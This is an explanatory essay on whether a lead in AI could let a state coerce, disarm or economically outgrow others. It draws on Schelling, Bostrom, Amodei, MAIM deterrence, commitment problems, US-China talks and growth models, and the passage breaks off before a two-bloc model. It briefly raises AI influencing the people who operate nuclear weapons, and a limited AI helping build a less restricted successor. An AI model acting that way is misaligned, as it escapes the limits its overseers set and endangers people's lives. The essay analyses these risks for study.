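# AI dominance as a means of coercing and destabilising other states

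## What it means to coerce a state with AI, and how the argument runs

A state coerces others through AI dominance when it uses a large lead in artificial intelligence to make them comply with its demands. It might threaten to cut a country off from the models or chips its economy depends on, or threaten attacks that the country cannot stop. A related claim is that people can misuse AI to unsettle a society's politics and damage its economy, which leaves its government less able to resist demands. Much of the writing on both claims is about future AI, but some is about the present, especially since June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to shut foreigners out of its best models.

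An AI lead is one state's advantage over others in AI capability, computing power or the supply of either. Compute is shorthand for the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. It usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans, while superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in all or nearly all fields. Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, similarly applies "early AGI" to systems that equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. Other definitions are economic, and METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, has collected some based on $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world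 output. The Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting of policymakers and security experts who could not treat the concept as settled but broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous systems could threaten economies and global stability. The definition matters less for coercion than one might expect, because a government can put pressure on another with a model that meets none of these definitions, provided the other government needs it.

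### Coercion since Schelling

The vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished coercion from brute force in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army that seizes a province uses brute force and doesn't need the defender's cooperation. Coercion depends on the target's decision. The coercer threatens harm, or starts to inflict it, and the target gives way because that hurts less. This works only if the coercer can withhold or stop the harm, because once it has done all the damage it can, it has nothing left to bargain with.

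Schelling then divided coercion into deterrence and compellence, a word he coined. Suppose the hospitals and banks of country B run on AI models operated by firms in country A. A warns that it will cut the service if B sells chip-making machines to A's rival. This is deterrence, because B can comply by doing nothing. Telling B to repeal a tax on A's technology firms by Friday or lose the service would be compellence, which demands a change in what the target is doing. Schelling thought compellence was harder. The target has to act publicly and by a deadline, and cannot easily pretend that it meant to do so anyway. The coercer also has to specify how much compliance is enough.

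Both kinds need a credible threat. B must believe that A can carry it out and that A will, even though A's own firms would lose customers in B. Both also need assurance, the promise that compliance will end the pressure. If B expects A to repeat the threat next month with a new demand, it gains nothing by repealing the tax and may as well refuse now.

These ideas yield four questions to put to any alleged case:

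1. Did one state demand something of another?
2. Did it threaten harm, or inflict it?
3. Did it attach a condition for relief, so that the target knew what would end the harm or prevent it?
4. Did the target have reason to believe the promise to stop?

If the answer to each of the first three questions is yes, the state is attempting coercion. The fourth question is about whether the attempt could work. Governments often make demands in private or leave the other side to guess them, so an outside observer may have to answer the first question with "unknown".

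Denial and secret sabotage resemble coercion but fail the test. Denial is withholding a capability from another state, to keep it weaker or to protect oneself, without demanding anything. Export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or services to foreign countries or persons, can be pure denial when the government imposing them wants its rival to go without chips and no concession would change its mind. They become coercion when the government offers to lift them in return for something. An intruder who secretly wrecks B's power grid hurts B badly, but B cannot stop the harm by conceding, because the intruder has not identified itself or made a demand.

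A country could also lose a great deal because of AI without anyone intending harm or coercing it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, includes among the risks of AI the relative economic and military decline of nations that adopt it too slowly.

### The argument in five premises

Writers on the subject tend to supply parts of the argument and leave the rest unsaid. Put together, it runs like this:

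1. A few states hold most of the world's AI capability.
2. Other states come to depend on that capability, or cannot defend themselves against it.
3. The leading state can hurt them or exclude them at low cost to itself.
4. It would choose to do so.
5. They cannot escape in time, whether by building their own AI, buying it elsewhere or banding together.

The conclusion is that the leading state can make the others comply. For this to follow, all five premises have to hold for the same leader, target and demand. A state whose banks depend on foreign AI might still refuse to give up territory to keep that access.

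The "or" in the second premise joins two rather different arguments, one of which is about force. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman and able to take ten cognitive actions for every one that anybody else can take. This "country of geniuses" is his image for a large data centre full of sufficiently powerful AI. He argues that if one state's military owned it, states without an equivalent could hardly defend themselves, and he likens the contest to a war between humans and mice.

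Amodei considers two objections. The first is that nuclear weapons might deter such a state. He is unsure they would, because powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, attack the satellites that detect launches or influence the people who operate the weapons. It might even win control of a country through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. The second objection is that defences will improve along with attacks. He replies that only comparably powerful AI could supply those defences, so the outcome still depends on who has it. He adds that the leader may pull further ahead because each generation of AI can help to build the next, which is his support for premise five.

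In Schelling's terms, the war with the mice is brute force, because humans want nothing from mice that mice could decide to hand over. The argument still bears on coercion, since a state that could clearly win such a war might get its way by threatening one. Strategists call that degree of superiority a decisive strategic advantage. But Amodei does not say what such a state would demand. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is more specific about the purpose in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. He writes that whoever controls the first superintelligence may gain enough power through cyberattacks, political influence or military force to inhibit others who are trying to build one. He calls that a major threat to states' sovereignty, though in the terms used above it is closer to denial than to coercion.

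The other argument is about dependence and does not require superhuman AI. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines "AI coercion" as the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. The article compares AI with oil. Trade in most commodities is spread over many sellers and has relatively few chokepoints, which are points in a supply chain that few actors control and others cannot easily bypass. In AI, a handful of companies can extend or withdraw access, and their home governments can pressure them to do so. This definition is much broader than Schelling's, because a state can "influence" another without demanding anything. It covers American controls on chip exports and Chinese controls on rare earths, both of which may turn out to be denial rather than coercion in his sense.

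The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, a leader reprinted from The Economist after the June order, comes closer to the strict sense. It sketches a hierarchy in which America keeps the best capabilities for itself, offers the next best to allies and sells a deliberately handicapped model to everyone else. President Trump already bargains with America's allies over trade, alliances and the dollar system, and the article suggests that AI could become the strongest lever of all. A government can use places in this hierarchy to coerce other states because it can grant, withhold and restore them. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives an example with a nearly explicit demand, in which technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxation or content moderation. But the coercer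 in that example is a company, and the argument needs a state that can direct the company.

Premises three and four, on cost and motive, get less attention than the rest. On cost, The Economist notes that by Anthropic's account 80% of its consumer use is outside the United States, and that America needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. On motive, writers mostly reason from precedent. Just Security's article cites the two governments' export restrictions as proof of willingness, and The Economist cites the June order. Amodei reasons from the character of the actors. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest concern, followed by democracies with strong AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He also wants a coalition of democracies to gain the lead and use it to contain autocracies and limit their abuses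 of AI. That would also be pressure, and possibly compellence, depending on what the coalition asked for.

If an AI lead compounds, as premise five claims, the leader will be better placed to make demands next year than it is now. The target knows this, so a promise to stop after one concession becomes harder to believe, even as the growing lead strengthens the threat. A target with any means of resisting therefore has more reason to use them early.

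### How much of the world's AI the leaders hold

The economics of AI favour a few large developers. As Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, explain, training a model and buying the machines to run it take a great deal of money up front, after which each query costs very little. High entry costs joined to economies of scale could leave the field to a small number of well-funded organisations. The national figures look like this:

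| Measure | Date | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world GPU cluster performance | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | not given | Segal |
| Compute, as a multiple of Europe's | June 2026 | perhaps 15 | not given | 1 | The Straits Times |
| Notable AI models | 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 | Segal |
| Private investment in AI | 2024 | over $109bn | not given | not given | Segal |
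| Private investment in AI | 2025 | $159bn | not given | not given | Just Security |

GPU clusters are groups of graphics processors that work together to train and run AI. The United States led China five to one by that measure in May 2025, while its lead in notable models was under three to one. Just Security's article repeats the counts of 40 and three next to its investment figure for 2025, but they match Segal's for 2024 and probably belong to that year. If the two investment figures are comparable, American spending rose by more than 40% in a year, so the shares from early 2025 may already be well out of date.

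Compute is probably the best indicator of dependence. A country that loses access to American models could turn to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run them. The difficulty is getting enough compute. The Economist estimates that Europe has about a fifteenth as much as America. Segal doubts the prospects of the middle powers, states with real resources that cannot match the United States or China in AI by themselves. He thinks they may never catch up if frontier models keep needing huge amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if AI starts to speed up its own development.

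Companies own most of what the table counts by country. Segal puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion from private investors in 2024. An American lead therefore depends partly on how far the US government can command American firms.

### Weakening a society first

The companion claim is that AI misuse can weaken a state from within. When someone misuses AI against a society and its politics or economy suffers, its government has less money or public trust with which to refuse a demand. The damage can be the threat itself, as when state A lets state B know that a flood of forged videos will stop once B changes its policy. It can also weaken B before a later demand, perhaps from a state that had no part in the damage.

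The 2025 expert report on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former presidents of the Assembly, supports the premise that AI could concentrate power and the fear that it could cause instability, but it does not argue that these lead to coercion. Jerome Glenn chaired the panel, whose members included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (The Millennium Project, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, 2025). The panel named six outcomes that it wanted governments to prevent, which the blogger dw2 reprints in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025). Under "power concentration", the panel warned that AGI in the hands of a few nations, corporations or elite groups could entrench their economic dominance, and that mass unemployment, a collapse of trust in institutions and AI-generated propaganda could follow.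 Another of the six is cyberattack on power grids, financial systems and healthcare by terrorists and organised criminals. None of the six describes one government making a demand of another.

Bengio also keeps the two apart in his paper, treating personalised AI persuasion as a threat to democratic processes under a separate heading from the threat to sovereignty. Amodei separates them more sharply. When he discusses economic disruption, he supposes that the country of geniuses trades peacefully with everyone, and asks whether it could cause mass unemployment even without coercing anyone. He predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* he still sees a decent possibility of significant and lasting job loss.

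Such harm would give the leader leverage only if it fell more heavily on the target than on the leader. If AI puts office workers out of work in both countries, neither government has obviously gained on the other. Weakening the target also helps only up to a point, because coercion in Schelling's sense requires someone in the target state who can make a decision and carry it out. A government that has lost its majority or its tax base may be easier to frighten, but it may also be unable to repeal the tax.

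## Theory on whether an AI lead could bring military control over other states

AI theorists have spent more than ten years working out how a lead in AI might grow into the superiority assumed in Amodei's war with the mice. They reason from assumptions because nobody has built a superintelligence. In this way they can identify which conditions have to hold before an AI lead becomes power over other governments, but they can tell very little about how likely those conditions are.

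The central concept is a decisive strategic advantage, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition of it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a later definition that adds duration: the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely. Both definitions require much more than winning one war against one opponent.

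Bostrom thought that whether one project would dominate depended largely on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within days, one project would probably finish before any competitor had started. If the change took decades, several projects could go through it at the same time and none would dominate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accepted the danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and asked how a threatened state would respond. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this line of thought the "dominance doctrine" and reconstructs it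 from its proponents' statements.

### How a lead might become control

The argument starts with AI systems that can do most of the work of AI research. Each generation would help build a better one, human researchers would no longer set the pace, and progress would speed up sharply. Theorists call this an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the work coding agents already do in AI engineering as arguably an early stage of it. The paper also cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which more than half of respondents gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

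Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. Proponents reply, according to Amadori and colleagues, that AI would work on these bottlenecks too, for instance by designing faster chips. AI may be able to do that, but a chip factory takes years to build, and the leader would have to get through such delays before anybody caught up.

An intelligence explosion would also turn a short lead in time into a much larger lead in capability. To use invented numbers, if AI capability doubles every twelve months and state A is six months ahead of state B, A's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as B's. If the doubling time falls to one month for both states and A stays six months ahead, its systems are 64 times as capable. This is roughly why Aschenbrenner could claim that a lead of a few months might be decisive.

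B might steal the leading model, however. A frontier model is a file, and a spy who copies it saves B the whole cost of training. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A defender of the dominance argument can answer that a stolen model would soon be out of date in an intelligence explosion, and that B needs compute to run it. China has much less compute than the United States, so it could run far fewer copies. Theft would probably shorten a lead without always ending it, and the outcome would depend on how often B could steal newer models.

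The leader then has to turn its better AI into weapons. Amadori and colleagues list what proponents expect, including coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences, new weapons of mass destruction and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Some of these come from a RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Their five problems are wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability. Only the first two support the idea that one state could control the rest. If non-experts had biological weapons, destructive power would be more widely spread, and the leader would be as exposed as anyone.

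### Nuclear retaliation as a limit

During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike if it attacked first. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this central to why they never fought a total war. A state that leads in AI and wants to dictate terms to a nuclear state has to remove the threat of a second strike. It could try to find and destroy the other side's hidden weapons, above all submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers. It could also try to shoot down any surviving missiles that are launched, or to block the order to fire.

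Aschenbrenner thought that superintelligence would allow a state with an AI lead to gain military control over others. Better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. In his view, the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. As the editors summarise him, AGI would give a state neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear opponent nor a perfect defence, because the task is enormously complex and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can also cheaply make it harder by building decoys, moving its weapons at random,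 disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and finding other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon concludes that even a state with a massive economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

Another invented example shows how hard a disarming strike would be. Suppose B has 100 launchers with one missile each, and A has a 0.99 probability of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance that A destroys all of them is only about 37%. If A also has a missile defence that stops nine in ten of the missiles B still fires, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 90%. That leaves about a 10% risk of at least one nuclear explosion on A's territory. The failures might also not be independent. If A's sensors share a flaw that nobody could discover in peacetime, A could miss a whole class of launchers at once.

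According to Patell and Guest, the leader has to bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions to hold. They cite *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, and a forthcoming study by Coates, who finds these conditions so demanding that even sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to bring a decisive strategic advantage. In practice, the leader would have to locate nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces, strike them almost simultaneously, intercept whatever it missed, and be confident beforehand that all this would work. It would have to do this against every nuclear power that might retaliate, since disarming China, for example, would still leave Russia able to respond.

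One reply is that this underrates superintelligence. For example, Amodei suggests that AI might influence the people who operate the weapons, and decoys are no help if a commander refuses to fire. Rendall and colleagues go further and compare people who speculate about a superintelligence disarming a deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it is weak support for the dominance argument because anyone can use it without naming a method. The warning also applies to the leading state, whose generals would have to risk their own cities on a plan they could neither test nor fully understand.

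Fearon's objection applies to states that have nuclear weapons and can hide them. Most states have no nuclear weapons. A state with an AI lead could defeat a non-nuclear state with much less than a decisive strategic advantage, unless a nuclear-armed ally was willing to fight for it, although nuclear powers have often failed to coerce weaker states by threatening them. The military version of the argument is therefore weakest when applied to China and Russia, the countries its proponents mostly have in mind.

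### Dictated terms and the case for striking first

Amadori and colleagues explain that if A gets its advantage anyway, it could stop every other AI programme in the world by attacking or threatening to attack, which would make its position permanent. It might also outgrow its rivals economically without a war. Aschenbrenner preferred that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. They would accept non-proliferation and safety rules, and in return the United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

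In Schelling's terms this is compellence, and its weak point is assurance. China would know before signing that once it had closed its AI programme, it would have no leverage left to hold the United States to the bargain.

The political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) how such a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. In a simplified example with invented numbers, A and B divide something worth 100 this year and again next year. If B fights now, it can expect to win 70 each year, but each side loses 20 in the war, so B can expect a total of 120 and A 40. If B waits, A can offer it the whole 100 this year, but A will be so strong next year that B will get only 10. B's total would then be 110, so it fights. A would gladly promise B 50 next year, which would leave both better off than war, but B cannot rely on the promise because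 A will have no reason to keep it by then. Better information would not prevent the war, since neither side has misunderstood anything.

With AI, the future shift in power is uncertain, so B has to guess how bad waiting would be. Patell and Guest point out that B may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that A is on track to get one, or that A would use it to threaten B's survival, which they call "trampling". In an illustrative example, B assigns a probability of 0.3 to the advantage being possible, 0.5 to A getting it if it is possible, and 0.4 to A trampling B once A has it. The product is 0.06. If B values its loss from being trampled at 100, the expected harm from waiting is 6, which is less than the harm from a preventive war that B values at 20, so B does better to wait. If B puts all three probabilities at 0.8, the product is about 0.51 and the expected harm from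 waiting is about 51, so B does better to go to war.

In an appendix, Patell and Guest derive a threshold that fits this example. B should hold back as long as the probability of being trampled is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled, which here is 0.2. In the first case, B would hold back even if it were sure that A would use the advantage, because the probability of being trampled would be only 0.15 (0.3 times 0.5). In the second case, A would have to lower B's estimate of the probability that A would use the advantage from 0.8 to about 0.31. Reassurance therefore matters most when B already believes that the technology works and that A will have it first.

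The calculation assumes that a preventive war would succeed. If an attack had a one-in-three chance of stopping A's programme, and failure left the danger unchanged, B would avert an expected harm of only 17 in the second case. That is less than the harm of 20 from going to war, so B would do better to wait. Against a nuclear-armed A, the harm from war might be far more than 20.

Rendall and colleagues give similar reasons for doubting that China or the United States would attack the other over AI. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. Still, they note that states have fought preventive wars before and that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be especially likely if one country could see that the other's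 AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

A state's beliefs about its rival may matter more than what the rival can do. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller argues that a state that fears a disarming strike may act first, even if such a strike is technically impossible. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when nobody knows how far the others have got, and she suggests that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners. Powell's mechanism gives some reason to side with Brundage. Openness removes misunderstandings, but a rival that can see exactly how quickly it is falling behind may have a stronger reason to attack.

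B can also race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out how supporters of racing rank the outcomes, with 4 for a state that races alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for a state that holds back alone. Under this ranking, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the ranking because they think racing is more dangerous and less likely to lead to domination than its supporters assume, and because one state's racing makes the other more likely to race.

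### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought such a project would typically end in extreme escalation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a superintelligence built by one state would threaten the survival of every other state, whether or not its builder kept control of it. They therefore expect superpowers not to accept a large disadvantage in AI, and to disable any project that threatens to create one. Because each side expects this, neither makes a bid for dominance. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

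MAIM reverses the roles in the dominance argument. B, which is behind, threatens to wreck A's data centres if A exceeds some level of capability. If the threat works, A cannot safely extend its lead, so the lead gives A less power over B than A's capabilities suggest.

The threat may not work. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He doubts that intelligence about the other side's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and he sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks, though less drastic than missiles, would work. Mueller adds that the threat of retaliation may not deter such attacks, because sabotage and assassination can stay secret and a state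 cannot easily punish an attacker it has not identified.

The missing threshold looks like the most serious of these difficulties. A deterrent threat works only if the target knows what to avoid. Nuclear powers can at least recognise a missile launch, but a data centre training a model to improve itself looks much like one training an ordinary chatbot. If B attacks early, it starts a war before A has crossed any clear line, and if it waits for proof, A may already be too strong.

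### Whether the leader could promise restraint

Patell and Guest suggest that the leader could instead reassure its rivals. The United States would commit not to threaten their survival, even if it obtained AI that made it easy to overpower them. This commitment would not cover lesser threats. The US government could honour it fully and still threaten to cut another country off from American models unless that country repealed a tax. The commitment would therefore reduce the risk of war without doing much about lesser coercion.

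Two problems make the commitment hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a state that AI has made much richer and stronger. That state's good behaviour while it was weak is also poor evidence of what it will do later. The second is the type-shift problem. In game theory a state's "type" is a hidden characteristic, here its willingness to trample, and standard models assume that it stays fixed. But governments and the people in them change, perhaps for the worse as dominance comes within reach. Under the illustrative figures above, if a decisive advantage is certain to arrive, preventive war becomes worthwhile for B when the chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive is just over one in five.

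Patell and Guest set up a game between two players, A and B. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends B a costly signal, and B decides whether to attack. If B waits, A obtains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Patell and Guest use four kinds of signal drawn from the work of the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Result in the game |
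|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters and allies would enforce | Restrains A if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending resources to show good faith | Fails |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | Fails |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by behaving well | Assets held by a third party | Restrains A if the loss is at least as large as the gain from trampling |

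Sunk and instalment costs fail for the same reason. An aggressive A wants to avoid a preventive war even more than a restrained one does, because it expects to dominate the world, so it will bear any cost the restrained A would. It bears that cost whether or not it later tramples B, so the cost doesn't affect that decision. The other two signals can work because they make trampling unprofitable even for an aggressive A, although in the basic game B still can't tell from them whether A is aggressive.

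Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other states normally enforce promises by refusing to cooperate next time, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage may not need their cooperation again. Holding assets in escrow does not depend on voters or other states disapproving, but Congress would probably agree to hand over far less than an aggressive government would expect to gain.

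Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling impossible or at least very difficult. The United States might build AI without the relevant abilities, or AI that reliably refused to use them against another country's sovereignty. B would then not need to trust American intentions, but it would have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that no unknown systems existed, which might mean inspecting much of the compute in the United States. Developers still cannot make models refuse reliably. An AI that does only civilian research might invent something with military uses, and a limited system might help build a successor without those limits.

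For the near future, they propose several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how a model should behave. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes that use AI, although a new rule might alarm B by suggesting that such weapons were close. Congress could also tighten its control over the use of force, but the wording would need care. For example, a 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might not meet either condition.

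Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas are stronger. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States trampled anyone. Weapons could carry "active shields", built-in constraints that let them fire only in response to an attack. Or an American first strike could automatically cut the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States would be very unlikely to agree to any of this today. They think it would be hard to convince a rival of American restraint if the rival was sure of being trampled, and more feasible if it had real doubts. The worked example supports this, since a rival with doubts needs only a little reassurance to stay below the threshold.

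### What the US-China talks have added

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. They held another round in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), which was published while President Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a safety channel, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general and does not refer to how capable the systems are.

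The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human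 control.

Bessent's version might reduce the danger of accidental war if both sides kept to it. It would not prevent trampling, because a president who personally ordered an AI-enabled strike on China's nuclear forces would be complying with it. An unwritten understanding is also what Patell and Guest call cheap talk, because a state gives up nothing by offering it. They do see some use in diplomacy, since regular meetings give each side evidence about the other's aims, let it find out whether its assurances are working, and provide a place to negotiate commitments that require each side to give something up. The September channel could do some of this if officials use it.

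Trump's other remarks on 20 November suggested that he wanted to keep the American lead in AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* reported him saying that the United States was first in AI, China was second and "there really is no third place". He wanted to sell China only older chips, and said he would accept selling it none. He also threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad. Such penalties would rule out placing chips in another country as a guarantee of American restraint.

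## Growth models on whether an AI lead could bring economic control

A state that leads in AI might also gain control over others by outgrowing them, without having to disarm them. A country's output now depends heavily on the size of its workforce, which no government can increase quickly. If AI and robots could do the work instead, a country could spend part of each year's output on more of them and produce still more the next year. Its growth would speed up, and its economy might eventually dwarf all the others.

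Nobody has seen an AI lead bring economic control, so researchers study the possibility with growth models. These models can show what an economic takeover would depend on, but their most important inputs are guesses.

### How quickly a leader could outgrow the rest

Suppose the leader produces 25% of world output, roughly the American share today. The ratio of its output to everyone else's is then 1 to 3. That ratio has to triple for the leader to produce half of world output, and grow 27-fold for it to produce 90%. If the leader grows 10% a year and the rest grow 3%, the ratio rises by about 6.8% a year (1.10 divided by 1.03), so the leader reaches half in about 17 years and 90% in about 50.

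| Leader's growth per year | Growth of the rest | Years to half of world output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 3% | 30 | 91 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 14 |
| 10% | 8% | 60 | 180 |
| 30% | 25% | 28 | 84 |

Embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to an economy's annual growth, according to a RAND model of the years 2025 to 2045. That would raise ordinary growth of 3% to 6.8%. China grew by close to 10% a year for three decades after 1978, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review, sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year for the whole world. It warns against high confidence in such growth because the forecast extends models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has observed them to work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes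 that Aschenbrenner thought the world might reach 30% by the end of this decade.

How soon a leading country reaches half of world output depends as much on other countries' growth as on its own. A leader growing at 30% a year while the rest grow at 25% takes longer to get there than one growing at 10% while the rest grow at 3%.

### When bigger economies grow faster

The table assumes constant growth rates. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from a research nonprofit, Tom Davidson assumes instead that growth accelerates as an economy gets larger. He uses the equation

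Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time in years and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate is k times its output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast.

If state A starts with an output of 2, state B starts with 1, and k is 0.02, A initially grows at 4% a year and B at 2%. A's economy is six times the size of B's after 20 years and 26 times the size after 24. In year 25 the formula makes A's output infinite, so it must stop describing reality before then. Davidson expects growth to continue until technology reaches its limits, by which time an economy might double within weeks.

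If countries trade freely, however, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. A United States with 25% of world output would face a bloc with 75%, which would grow three times as fast. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else on its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if the winner of an AI race falls short of a decisive advantage, the other nations acting together may still catch up.

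Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. He says Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The 70% figure is right if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. But Britain's share peaked at about 9% on the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, and a rise from about 1% to 9% is weak evidence that a country can go from 25% to 70%. A coalition is easier to imagine, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

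No country makes everything it needs. America would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about lithography before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. An economy growing 10% a year would need almost 12 years to recover, and one growing 30% a year would need about four. A leader could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms of trade.

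Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses. This is a large omission because analysts going back to Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, as Rendall and colleagues note. Expecting A to outgrow it gives B the same reason to attack early as expecting A to become militarily stronger.

### A model with two blocs

The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma treats copying between countries as a variable. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leading and a following bloc in which AI can fully replace human labour. He tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI, x, and the gap in how widely they use it, z, both in logarithms. When both blocs have enough hardware and the initial head start has ended, the gaps change like this:

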